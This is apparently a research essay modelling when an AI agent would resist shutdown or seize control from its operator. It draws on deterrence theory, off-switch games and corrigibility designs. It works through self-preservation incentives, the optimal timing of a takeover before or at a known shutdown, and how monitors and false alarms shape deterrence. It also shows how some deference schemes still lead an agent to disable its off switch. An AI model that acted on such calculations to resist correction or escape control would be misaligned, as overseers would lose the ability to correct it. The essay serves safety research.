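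An operator may be unpredictable unintentionally. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observes that even a well-run government has no firm plan for every contingency, and that its response to a crisis depends partly on who happens to be in the room and which studies its staff have finished. A company that discovers a problem with an agent late on a Friday may find its own response just as hard to predict.

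### A random date

Saklakov's model is the simplest case of random timing: an agent can take control permanently, and its attempt always succeeds. The agent earns 1 in each round it runs, and after each round the operator shuts it down with probability p. If the agent takes control, or "confronts" the operator, it loses that round's reward plus a one-time amount C.

Let V be the value of never confronting. The agent gets 1 now and, if it survives, faces the same situation one round later. So V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, where γ is the discount factor, and therefore

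V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Confronting at once is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, because the agent earns 1 in every round from the next one onwards. It confronts when C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so a patient agent would give up almost 49 rounds' reward to remove a 1 per cent risk. The threshold falls to about 8 at a risk of 0.1 per cent and rises to about 90 at 10 per cent. Patience matters at least as much as the size of the risk. An agent with γ = 0.9 facing a 10 per cent risk would give up only 3.7 rounds' reward.

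Every round looks the same to this agent, so it confronts the operator either immediately or never. If confronting is worthwhile, waiting only exposes the agent to the risk it wants to remove.

### A known date

Now suppose the operator announces that it will shut the agent down after exactly 100 rounds. A 1 per cent risk per round also gives the agent 100 rounds on average, so only the uncertainty has changed. This comparison is not in Saklakov's paper. Complying is now worth

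(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 63.4,

compared with 50.25 when the date is random. Discounting accounts for the difference. A shutdown in round 50 takes away rounds that the agent values highly, while surviving to round 150 adds rounds that it values much less. A certain date is therefore better for the agent than a random one with the same average.

It might seem to follow that the agent has less reason to confront, and in the early rounds this is true. But an agent that knows the date can collect its reward for 99 rounds and decide in the last one. Complying then brings 1 more and nothing afterwards, while confronting is worth 99 − C. The agent confronts whenever C is below 98. (This is Saklakov's own threshold with p = 1, since in the last round shutdown is certain.)

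An agent with C = 40 confronts in round 1 if the date is random. If it knows the date, it waits until round 100, because waiting is worth about 85 and confronting immediately is worth 59. An agent with C = 70 never confronts if the date is random, but does so in the last round if the date is fixed. A random date therefore makes agents confront earlier, but over a narrower range of C.

An operator could guarantee 50 rounds and leave the date open after that. An agent with a cost below 48.75 would then wait until the guarantee ran out. The operator would get 50 rounds of useful work without changing which agents eventually confront it.

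### When earlier cuts lower the odds

Waiting for the last round makes sense only if the agent can still succeed then. Suppose confronting succeeds with probability s, and failure ends the agent's run. Under the 1 per cent random risk, confronting is worth 99s − C, so the threshold for C becomes 99s − 50.25. If s is 0.6, the agent would confront only if C were below about 9. If s is below about 0.51, it would accept the risk even if C were zero.

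An agent in the last round before a known shutdown has almost nothing to lose, so low odds deter it much less. It confronts if C is below 99s − 1, which is 18.8 at odds of s = 0.2.

An operator with a fixed date therefore has a reason to lower the agent's chance of success well before the end. Suppose a cut after round 50 reduces that chance from 1 to 0.4 but leaves the agent's reward unchanged. In the last round, the agent would now confront only if C were below 38.6. But the agent knows the cut is coming, and in round 50 it is still certain to succeed. Confronting then is worth 99 − C, while complying for the remaining 51 rounds is worth about 40.1.

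| What the agent expects | When it confronts, if it does | Costs at which it confronts |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown at random, 1% a round | Round 1 | below 48.75 |
| Shutdown after round 100 | Round 100 | below 98 |
| The same, with a cut after round 50 that lowers the odds to 0.4 | Round 50 | below about 58.9 |

The earlier cut stops agents whose cost is between about 59 and 98 from confronting at all and makes the others act 50 rounds sooner. With a random shutdown date, the same cut would change nothing, because an agent willing to confront would already have done so in round 1.

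### An uncertain size

The random event could also be a partial cut. Suppose it permanently leaves the agent a share k of its reward but ends its ability to resist. Complying is then worth 50.25 + 49.75k, and the threshold is 48.75 − 49.75k. The agent would give up about 24 to avoid the risk of losing half of its reward, but only about 4 to avoid the risk of losing a tenth. Because the threshold is linear in k, an agent that must decide beforehand cares only about the average size of the cut. A cut that always takes half affects its decision in the same way as one equally likely to take everything or nothing.

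The spread of cut sizes matters when the agent can see a cut before deciding whether to resist it. In the dial example, the agent had a 0.2 chance of resisting successfully and lost 1 by trying, so it resisted any cut above 5. An operator that always cut 4 would meet no resistance, but one that cut 2 or 6 with equal probability would meet resistance half the time, even though its average cut was also 4.

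Yet this agent has less reason to preempt. If the cut is equally likely to be 1 or 10, resisting before the agent knows the size is worth 0.2 × 5.5 − 1 = 0.1. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 10 − 1) = 0.5, because the agent can then resist only the large cut. If a large cut came so quickly that the agent's chance of resisting successfully fell to 0.1, waiting would be worth nothing and the agent would preempt. Unpredictability therefore makes early resistance attractive mainly when it also removes the agent's chance to respond.

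### Saklakov's broader claims

Saklakov claims that, for almost all reward functions, an agent whose objective contains no penalty for harming people has a positive incentive to take control. That claim is much stronger than these thresholds support. His own examples include agents with ordinary rewards that would lose by confronting. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an agent whose cost of confronting is 50 does better to comply. An agent with γ = 0.5 would not confront even if the cost were zero and it faced a 50 per cent risk of shutdown every round, because the reward it would give up in the present round is larger than what it expects to gain later.

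The claim rests on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about the end states that an optimal agent avoids. As Saklakov uses it, the theorem leaves out what the agent loses by avoiding them, but his thresholds depend on that loss. The safer conclusion is that most patient agents would remove a risk of shutdown if they could do so with certainty and at little loss, which are demanding conditions. In his main example, a system that would succeed only half the time has no reason to confront.

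Saklakov also assumes, for simplicity, that the risk of shutdown is the same whatever the agent does. Thorstad discusses a set-up from Thornley in which the agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. An agent might also lower the risk legitimately, by doing its work well and staying within its permissions. If good conduct reduced the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, complying would be worth 66.9 instead of 50.25. The agent would then give up at most about 32 to confront.

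### Conduct has to make a difference

A threat of restriction can discourage misconduct only if good conduct makes restriction less likely. Let p be the risk of shutdown after a round of compliance, and m the risk after a round of misconduct. Misconduct here is something short of seizing control, such as using a forbidden tool, and it gains the agent b. The agent keeps to the rules when

b < γ(m − p)V,

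where V is the value of complying from then on. This condition is worked out here from Saklakov's payoffs. If m equals p, the right-hand side is zero and the threat does nothing, however frightening it is.

Shutting down compliant agents weakens the threat by narrowing the gap between m and p and by lowering V, because an agent that expects to lose its future anyway has less to protect. The table uses γ = 0.99.

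| Risk after compliance | Value of complying | Largest gain deterred if m is 50% | Largest gain deterred if m is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 49.5 | 99 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 24.4 | 49.3 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 3.6 | 8.2 |

When a compliant agent's risk of being shut down rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the gap in the middle column shrinks only from 49 to 40 points, but the deterrent falls by 85 per cent. Harsher treatment of misconduct cannot make up for this. An operator that punishes every violation but also shuts down a compliant agent 10 per cent of the time deters less than one that catches half of all violations and wrongly shuts down a compliant agent 1 per cent of the time.

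A stricter monitor can therefore weaken deterrence. Suppose an operator replaces a monitor that catches 50 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of compliant rounds with one that catches 90 per cent but raises false alarms in 5 per cent. The largest gain from a violation that the monitor can deter falls from 24.4 to about 14. The new monitor may still be the better choice if a single missed violation would be disastrous, but the operator should not count on it to improve the agent's incentives.

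Adding random shutdowns to keep the agent alert similarly weakens deterrence. If the operator keeps the original monitor but also shuts the agent down at random in 4 per cent of rounds, the largest gain from misconduct it can deter falls to about 8. Punishing misconduct at random is different, because a 50 per cent chance of punishment still gives the agent a reason to comply.

### False alarms, wrong suspects and milder penalties

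Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study these errors in a model of cyberattacks. Any one of several attackers may strike, and a defender who sees only a noisy signal decides whom to punish. A *false alarm* is a signal of attack when nobody attacked, a *detection failure* is an attack without a signal, and *misidentification* is a signal that points to someone other than the attacker. Each attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the increase in expected punishment from striking, which is the one-round version of the condition above.

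In the model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, deterrence is stronger when there are fewer false alarms, and when a defender fails to detect an attack rather than blaming the wrong attacker. An operator may therefore do better to miss an incident than to restrict the wrong agent for it. Detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken deterrence.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. An operator that runs several agents under one shared account could face this problem. Separate accounts would let it see which agent did what, so one agent's misconduct would not draw suspicion away from the others.

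*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* shows that a defender always benefits from gaining a means of retaliation more destructive than any it had before, but that gaining a less destructive one can sometimes undermine deterrence. If misconduct raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, a shutdown that reduces the agent's payoff by 50 deters misconduct that would gain the agent less than 25. If the operator instead uses a partial cut that reduces the payoff by only 5 wherever it would previously have shut the agent down, it deters only gains below 2.5. But a compliant agent loses much less when a false alarm leads to a partial cut, so it keeps more of the future payoff that makes compliance worthwhile.

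Baliga and his co-authors find that a defender does better if it can commit to its responses in advance. It should not always commit to harsher ones, and a milder response may be best when the source of an attack is especially unclear. For an operator, this favours a published rule with large cuts for clear evidence of misconduct and small, reversible ones for doubtful alarms.

### Sparing an agent that complies

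Political scientists call this requirement *coercive assurance*, the promise not to punish a target that complies. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) argues that even a severe and credible threat can fail if the target does not believe this promise. His main case is the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. Defense Priorities, a think tank, draws a similar lesson from Schelling. A target that faces an unconditional threat has no reason to comply, and complying may leave it more vulnerable. An AI agent is in this position if its odds fall with every cut it accepts.

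Strengthening a threat can weaken the assurance that compliance will go unpunished. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's later book, calls this the *assurance dilemma*. A switch that lets any employee shut an agent down instantly makes shutdown more likely after misconduct, but it also makes it easier to shut down an agent that has done nothing wrong. Requiring a second employee to confirm the evidence would slow the operator's response, but it might reduce the risk of shutdown more for a compliant agent than for one that misbehaves.

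Whether a target believes an assurance depends on the coercer's power and reputation for restraint, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. An operator usually has far more power than its agent, which makes its assurances harder to believe. It therefore has to rely on its record, and every arbitrary restriction makes that record worse.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

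Saklakov analyses a separate game in which the human can trust the agent or shut it down first. He concludes that no stable peace is possible if the agent would get at least as much from confronting the human as from complying, because a rational human who knows this will shut it down first. A peaceful equilibrium can exist if the agent would do worse by confronting than by complying.

Saklakov calculates the agent's incentive using a fixed shutdown risk, which is a problem because in a peaceful equilibrium the human trusts the agent and would presumably shut it down less often. With no shutdown risk, complying is worth 100 and confronting is worth 99 − C, where C is the agent's cost of confronting, so the agent complies whatever the value of C. If a 0.1 per cent risk remains for unrelated reasons, such as the project losing its funding, the agent confronts only if C is below about 8.

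An agent with a cost of 20 cooperates if it expects a trusting operator and a 0.1 per cent risk, but confronts if it expects a wary operator and a 1 per cent risk. The operator does best to trust an agent that will cooperate and shut down one that will confront it. Both pairs of expectations are therefore self-fulfilling, so the agent's incentive alone does not determine whether there will be conflict. Saklakov nearly makes this point when he notes that an agent expecting an attack has more reason to confront, but his criterion leaves it out.

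### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling illustrates such expectations with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks *he* is about to shoot, and so on. In the chapter, first published in 1958 as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling asks whether a small initial risk can grow in this way between two rational players.

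In Schelling's example, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking when it should not, whether by accident or because of a motive that the payoffs leave out. Attacking is worth (1 − P)h, and restraint is worth (1 − P) − Ph. Restraint is therefore better when

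P < 1 − h.

With h = 0.5, each side tolerates a risk of up to one half. At P = 0.2, restraint is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. Schelling was surprised to find that fear does not spiral gradually. As long as both sides can see that the risk is below the limit, neither has to worry about the other's fear, and fear does not make an attack more likely. If the risk is above the limit for even one side, both are certain to attack.

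Small risks can still add up. If two sides take turns and one of them has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake at each turn, the total risk passes one half after 35 turns. In a game that long, the other side would attack at the start. Likewise, an operator that rarely makes arbitrary cuts may look safe over a week but dangerous over a year.

Schelling's general rule allows for asymmetrical payoffs. A player holds back when the odds of an unprovoked attack, P/(1 − P), are lower than the loss from attacking a peaceful opponent divided by the loss from failing to attack a hostile one. Suppose an agent gets 10 from being left alone, 8 from resisting a peaceful operator, 3 if both act at once, and 0 from a surprise cut. The ratio is (10 − 8)/(3 − 0), or 2/3, so the agent holds back if it puts the chance of an arbitrary cut below 40 per cent. If the operator guaranteed it something worth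 2 after a surprise cut, such as a later return to service, the ratio would be 2/1 and the limit would rise to 67 per cent.

Schelling adds that a player can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the other. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can do business only if both locks are in place. An operator could similarly give notice before routine cuts, as long as it could still act at once in an emergency.

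### Warning systems that feed on each other

A real spiral appears when both sides rely on imperfect warnings. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or make the opposite error, and adjusting the settings to reduce one error makes the other more likely. A side that fears attack will therefore accept more false alarms. This increases the risk that it will attack by mistake, which gives its opponent reason to accept more false alarms too.

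Suppose an operator's monitor would trigger a mistaken shutdown 2 per cent of the time if the agent were known to be peaceful, and an agent would mistakenly resist 1 per cent of the time if it did not fear the operator. If each side's rate of mistakes then rises by half of the other's, the two rates settle at about 3.3 and 2.7 per cent. If each rises by nine tenths of the other's, both settle at about 15 per cent, and if each rises by the full amount or more, they never settle at low levels. These invented figures illustrate how heavily the danger depends on how strongly each side reacts. An operator that tightened its automatic triggers whenever an agent behaved cautiously could cause the behaviour it was trying to detect.

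### Fear of a hostile minority

Schelling's two players know the basic risk exactly. Fear spreads further if each side knows its own motives but can only guess at the other's. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call the result the *Hobbesian trap*. A few players would attack even a peaceful opponent. Others, whom Baliga and Sjöström call security-seekers, prefer peace but would attack if they expected an attack, to avoid losing the first-mover advantage.

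A numerical example shows how a small hostile minority can ruin peace. Peace gives each side 0.5. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent wins everything with probability 0.8, but fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.25. Attacking also brings a private loss, which varies by player and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.045 and 0.298.

Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 before the private cost, so only the 2 per cent of players whose cost is below 0.05 prefer it to peace. But the risk of meeting one of them makes attack worthwhile for players with slightly higher costs, which raises the share of attackers to about 4 per cent. That increases the risk again, and the share grows to 6 per cent. In this example the process stops only when everyone attacks, although 98 per cent of players would have preferred peace with a peaceful opponent.

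Baliga and Sjöström show that a visible act of restraint can break the chain. Suppose a player must mobilise before it can attack, and each side can see whether the other has mobilised. A security-seeker who does not mobilise risks disaster if its opponent is hostile, but gives every other security-seeker a reason to stay peaceful. With the numbers above, there is an equilibrium in which fewer than 4 per cent of players mobilise, and the chance of war falls from certainty to about 4 per cent. An operator could show similar restraint by building into its own systems a delay that it could not skip and that the agent could observe.

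Restraint is not always the right response. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish situations in which toughness provokes the other side from those in which it makes the other side back down. Toughness tends to provoke when moving first brings a large advantage. If the advantage is small, an agent that expects a firm operator may give way.

### Slightly different views of the same situation

Even without a hostile minority, two sides can fail to keep a peace that both want. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) considers players who each have a very accurate but slightly different estimate of what peace is worth. Neither player can be certain that the other's estimate is high enough to keep the other peaceful. The paper separates two motives for attack. The *predatory* motive depends on the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, and the *preemptive*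 motive depends on how much better it is to attack at the same time as the opponent than to be attacked while peaceful.

If both sides know all the payoffs exactly, peace is possible whenever neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. If their estimates of the payoffs differ slightly, peace also depends on each side's preemptive gain, which is how much better it does by attacking than by staying peaceful when the other side attacks. This holds even as the errors shrink toward zero. Peace survives if the product of the two sides' losses from attacking a peaceful opponent, relative to staying at peace, exceeds the product of their preemptive gains.

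The agent in the example above gets 10 from peace, 8 from acting first, 3 from a simultaneous fight and 0 from being caught by surprise. Suppose the operator's payoffs for the same outcomes are 10, 7, 5 and 2. The agent prefers peace to attacking first by 2 and the operator by 3, for a product of 6. Each gains 3 by not being caught unprepared, for a product of 9. Peace fails because 9 is greater than 6. If the operator guarantees the agent 2 after a surprise cut, the agent's gain from not being caught unprepared falls to 1, the second product falls to 3, and peace survives. The guarantee must not also reward an agent that attacks first, because that would strengthen the predatory motive.

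An outside body that settles disputes after a delay makes being attacked less harmful, but it also shortens the conflict that an attacker would have to endure. With full information, only the effect on the attacker matters, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that late intervention always makes peace harder to sustain. When the two sides' estimates differ slightly, late intervention can help sustain peace, especially if the victim of a surprise attack would otherwise fall further and further behind. An appeals process for restricted agents would probably be such a case, since an agent that has lost its access cannot recover by itself.

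A large inequality in strength can also make peace easier, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side gains almost nothing by moving early. If an agent would lose whether or not it saw a cut coming, it gains nothing from preemption, so the operator's unpredictability gives it no added incentive to act first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel warn that the weaker side must still be strong enough to deter an attack. An agent might instead be protected by the value of its work, which the operator would lose by shutting it down. But their result applies to a settled inequality, and an operator partway through a series of cuts is still widening the gap.

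## Agents designed to accept cuts

So far the agent has served its own objective, and the operator has had to manage its incentives with schedules, promises and payments. A designer could instead try to build an agent that accepts cuts. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but have mostly analysed them for a single decision about a single shutdown. An agent that would accept a single cut may still fight the first of three, as in the three-round game, so each design also has to work when the agent foresees a series of cuts.

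### Deference that rests on uncertainty

In the off-switch game, an agent that wants what the operator wants lets the operator decide because the decision carries information. An unreliable operator provides less of it. Wängberg and colleagues show that the agent's choice depends on five figures: the probability p that its action is good, the average gain g if it is good, the average loss l if it is bad, and the operator's reliability in each case. Let a be the chance that the operator blocks a good action and d the chance that it stops a bad one. Waiting is better than acting when

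(1 − p) × d × l > p × a × g.

An overcautious operator can make an agent less willing to defer than a lax one would. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that its action is good, with a payoff of +2 if it is good and −3 if it is bad. If the operator stops every bad action but also blocks a tenth of the good ones, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.15 but gives up an expected gain of 0.19, so the agent acts without asking. If the operator instead missed half of the bad actions but never blocked a good one, the agent would wait.

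Over several rounds, the agent also learns from the operator's earlier decisions. Suppose the value of the action stays the same, and in each round the operator independently has a 5 per cent chance of error, whether the action is good or bad. An agent that is 95 per cent sure the action is good defers in round 1. If the operator then tells it to stop, its confidence falls to 50 per cent, and it agrees that stopping is right. If the operator approves, its confidence rises to 99.7 per cent. It would now defer only to an operator with an error rate of at most 0.4 per cent, so it does not ask in round 2. If the operator orders it to stop in that round anyway, its confidence falls back to 95 per cent, and it still expects acting to be better than stopping.

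The same order would have stopped this agent at the start. The agent becomes more willing to accept a cut after a run of cuts, and less willing after a run of approvals. This holds only while the question stays the same. An agent has new reason to defer if it knows the operator has new evidence, or if it faces a new kind of task.

A formula for normally distributed beliefs shows both effects. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, consider an agent that expects its action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The operator approves an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), so a larger β means poorer judgement. The agent defers exactly when

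|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With μ = 1.5, σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2 and the agent defers. If learning reduces σ to 1.5, the limit falls to about 1.1 and the agent acts on its own. If σ stays at 2 but β doubles, the limit falls to 1 and the agent also acts on its own.

An operator may also look less reliable than it is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that some people cannot rank two options. If forced to choose, they may choose differently another day. An agent that assumes they have a complete ranking will read the reversal as a mistake. For example, an operator torn between safety and usefulness might restrict a tool one week and restore it the next, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the operator's judgement was poor.

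While this agent still defers to the operator, it needs no promise about later cuts, because it wants the operator to make any cut that is right. The commitment problem returns when the agent trusts its own judgement more than the operator's and expects some later cut to be wrong.

### When the agent knows something the operator does not

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, both sides are rational and want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the situation. In the main example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

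| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user can't tell from the question whether the code is legacy or modern. Running the code on version 1.0 gives an average result of −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so the user agrees, and the overall average is 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any code the assistant asks about is modern, and still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. Under this strategy, the assistant bypasses the user half the time, although it has no goal of its own.

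Deferring every time is one of the best strategies if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't know. If the assistant does know something more, giving the user more information can make it defer less often. In a second example, there are three versions. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running the code. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user makes fewer decisions.

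The published game lasts one round, but it can be extended to several tasks. Suppose a worried operator stops the assistant from running any code without approval. That lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1, a loss of 0.75 per task. If opposing the cut would certainly succeed and would reduce the shared payoff by 1, the assistant accepts the cut for one task but opposes it if it expects the restriction to last for two, which would lose 1.5. The assistant believes it is opposing the cut on the operator's behalf.

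Better communication can solve this. If the assistant could report the type of code and then wait, the user would run it only in the two good cases, for an average payoff of 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that always deferring is among the best strategies whenever the agent can pass on everything it has observed. A channel that carries only part of this information may not help, and adding one possible message can make an agent that always deferred almost never defer. An operator that plans to restrict an agent's permissions should therefore keep the agent's reporting channel open, even if it cuts everything else.

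### Putting deference above the task

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's beliefs could penalise resistance. In the three-round game, resisting the first of three cuts is worth 4.4 to the agent and accepting is worth 3, so a penalty of 1.4 is enough. But if the game lasts n rounds and the operator makes its three cuts at the start, resisting is worth 1.8n − 1 and accepting is still worth 3. The penalty must be at least 1.8n − 4, which is 14 for ten rounds and 176 for a hundred, so a fixed penalty that works in short tests may be too small for a long run.

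Ranking deference above the task avoids this by making sure that no task reward can outweigh it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each utility has a weight, from α₁ for deference down to α₅ for the task. If B is the most that the task utility can gain or lose, the weights must satisfy

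α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|,

where |c| is the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect, at most 1. The single-round theorem states that every optimal policy then waits whenever waiting is possible, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, chooses the least disruptive option and pursues the task within those limits. This holds however the two sides' information differs and however often the human errs, because the agent gets its reward for waiting itself, whatever the human then decides.

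A trained agent would only approximate these utilities. Nayebi bounds the chance of failure in one round by C × ε, where ε is the planner's shortfall from the best policy plus four times the largest error in the learned utility, and C depends on how far the weights exceed the required gaps. With B = 1, |c| = 0.5 and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, C is 3.2, so an ε of 0.01 limits the chance of failure to 3.2 per cent. Such a small ε is hard to achieve because it depends on the largest error over every possible history, while training usually controls the average error on sampled cases.

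An agent that always defers can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and a careless overseer approves everything. The agent asks every time, gets permission and acts, which yields −2. The theorem guarantees the operator's control, but the benefit of that control depends on how the operator uses it.

The multi-round theorem needs much stronger assumptions, because the agent now adds up its rewards for deference over time. Suppose the agent knows that the operator will switch it off if it waits, and that this ends its rewards. With the weights above and a discount factor of 0.9, waiting earns 10 for deference and nothing later. Disabling the switch and acting brings −10 for failing to defer and −7 for damaging the switch, but the agent can then collect 10 for deference in every later round, which is worth 90 after discounting. Counting only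 these two utilities, the agent gets 73 by disobeying once and 10 by obeying, so it would resist shutdown to collect the later rewards for deference.

Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring each safety margin to exceed the most that later rounds could change. He notes that raising the top weight alone cannot achieve this once the discount factor γ is 0.5 or more, and proposes limiting the rewards as well. The other margins are more restrictive. The smallest is less than α₄, while the allowance for later rounds is more than 9α₄γ/(1 − γ), so the conditions as stated can hold together only if γ is below 0.1. An agent that foresees a long schedule and cares about it has a much higher γ, so the guarantee does not cover it. Such an agent would not necessarily fail, since the allowance assumes that every later round turns out as badly as possible.

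Even for an impatient agent, the guarantee weakens quickly as rounds are added. A mistake in a late round barely lowers the discounted total, so even a slightly imperfect planner may make one. With γ = 0.05, the bound for three rounds contains a factor of 1 + 20 + 400 = 421. Nayebi also models gradual loss of control as a meter running from 0 to 1, and bounds the chance that it passes a level λ within T rounds by exp(−λ²/(2T)). Because the meter stops at 1, the bound for ten rounds cannot fall below about 95 per cent, so it gives little assurance against slow erosion.

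The problem arises when an agent tries to maximize its total obedience over time. An agent with a rule against resisting the current cut, whatever the effect on later obedience, would avoid it. The agent could foresee any number of further cuts and still accept the current one, because later rounds would not affect its decision. It is a separate question whether training can produce such a rule or only a strong preference that resembles it.

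### Indifference and missing preferences

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to cuts. The designer adjusts the agent's utility so that it expects the same total with or without the cut, which leaves it no reason to influence the operator's decision. In the three-round game, the adjustment has to cover later cuts too. If it restores only the unit the agent loses in round 1, accepting all three cuts is worth 4, and the agent still prefers the 4.4 from resisting. If it restores everything the three cuts take, accepting is worth 9.

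In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong applied a related idea to agents that learn from rewards. A *safely interruptible* agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and eventually behaves as if none were coming. An agent that ignored later cuts would accept the first one in the three-round game, because it would value acceptance at 6. But it would plan poorly, since it might start a job that the next cut will prevent it from finishing. Nayebi adds that indifference does not make an agent honest or ensure that systems it builds will also accept shutdown.

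Indifference is also hard to combine with usefulness. Benavoli and colleagues summarise two results by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to make that happen. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley also notes that a patient agent may accept a loss now to gain control of the button later, which gives it a reason to preempt in this game.

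His proposed solution is an agent that has preferences only between *trajectories* (complete courses of events) of the same length. It prefers ten rounds of good work to ten rounds of bad work, but has no preference between ten rounds and five. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between two jobs would choose whichever offered an extra pound, while someone who cannot compare them might still have no preference. Small advantages therefore need not lead the agent to lengthen its run, and it has no reason to give anything up for control of the button, however many shutdown decisions it foresees.

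A partial cut, such as removing a tool, may leave the agent running for just as long as before. The agent may then prefer to keep the tool as strongly as any other agent would. In the three-round game, if an agent with no capacity still counts as running, every outcome lasts three rounds, and the agent resists because its payoff is 4.4 from resisting and 3 from accepting.

The proposal could even make partial cuts harder. Suppose that failed resistance ends the run at once, and the operator plans to cut twice and leave the agent one unit. Accepting the cuts and resisting successfully both give three-round runs, worth 4 and 8 respectively, after subtracting the loss from resisting. An agent that ignored how its choices affect the length of its run would compare only these two outcomes and resist, even with a 0.1 chance of success, so the threat of shutdown would not deter it. Thornley's condition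 on preferences does not by itself determine how an agent should treat such gambles, but extending it this way would be dangerous here.

A designer could redefine length as the total computing time used. The agent would then not compare trajectories with and without a cut to its computing budget, but it would also lose its reason to save computing time. More generally, the designer could give the agent preferences only between trajectories with the same permissions in every round. The agent would then have no reason to resist the loss of a tool, but the trajectories would fall into many separate classes. With ten tools, each of which the operator may remove in any of three rounds or never, there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million. Training could sample only some of them, and the agent would have to generalise to the rest. The agent might also stop asking for permissions it needed.

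Benavoli and colleagues prefer an absolute priority. In their design, the human has the incomplete preferences, and the agent ranks compliance with a shutdown instruction above any amount of task value. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no number of lesser gains adds up to the greater one. Unlike a fixed penalty, this priority does not weaken as the task grows longer. The agent prefers to shut down when the human instructs it to, and otherwise prefers to keep operating.

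Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown a good subject for such a rule because the instruction is clear. A rule against killing is harder, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident and a literal reading might forbid it. Partial cuts fall somewhere between, because an agent told to use fewer resources has to decide what counts. The priority also takes effect only once the human has given the instruction, and they do not model time. An agent that foresees an instruction might try to talk the operator out of giving it, without disobeying.

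### Shared interests over many rounds

The Oversight Game runs over many rounds, and in each one the agent decides whether to act alone or ask. Overman and Bayati study when giving the agent more autonomy is safe for the human. Their main condition is that the game has a *potential*, a single quantity Φ. When one player changes strategy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's value. The human's value is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's strategy. They also assume that this remainder does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking, which rules out a human who benefits simply from being asked.

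If the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, Φ rises by the same amount. The human's value changes by that rise plus the change in the remainder. Neither is negative, so the human cannot be worse off. This proof covers one change at a time, with the human's strategy fixed.

The conditions hold if both players have the same reward, and a weaker result holds if their rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per round, a change that helps the agent can reduce the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For κ = 0.01, this bound is 0.4 when γ = 0.9 and 4 when γ = 0.99. Both are 4 per cent of the value of receiving 1 in every round.

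Overman and Bayati tried the design in a small grid world where an existing policy walked through lava that was absent during its training. The human player could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The share of runs with a violation fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both players learned to intervene only 28 per cent of the time.

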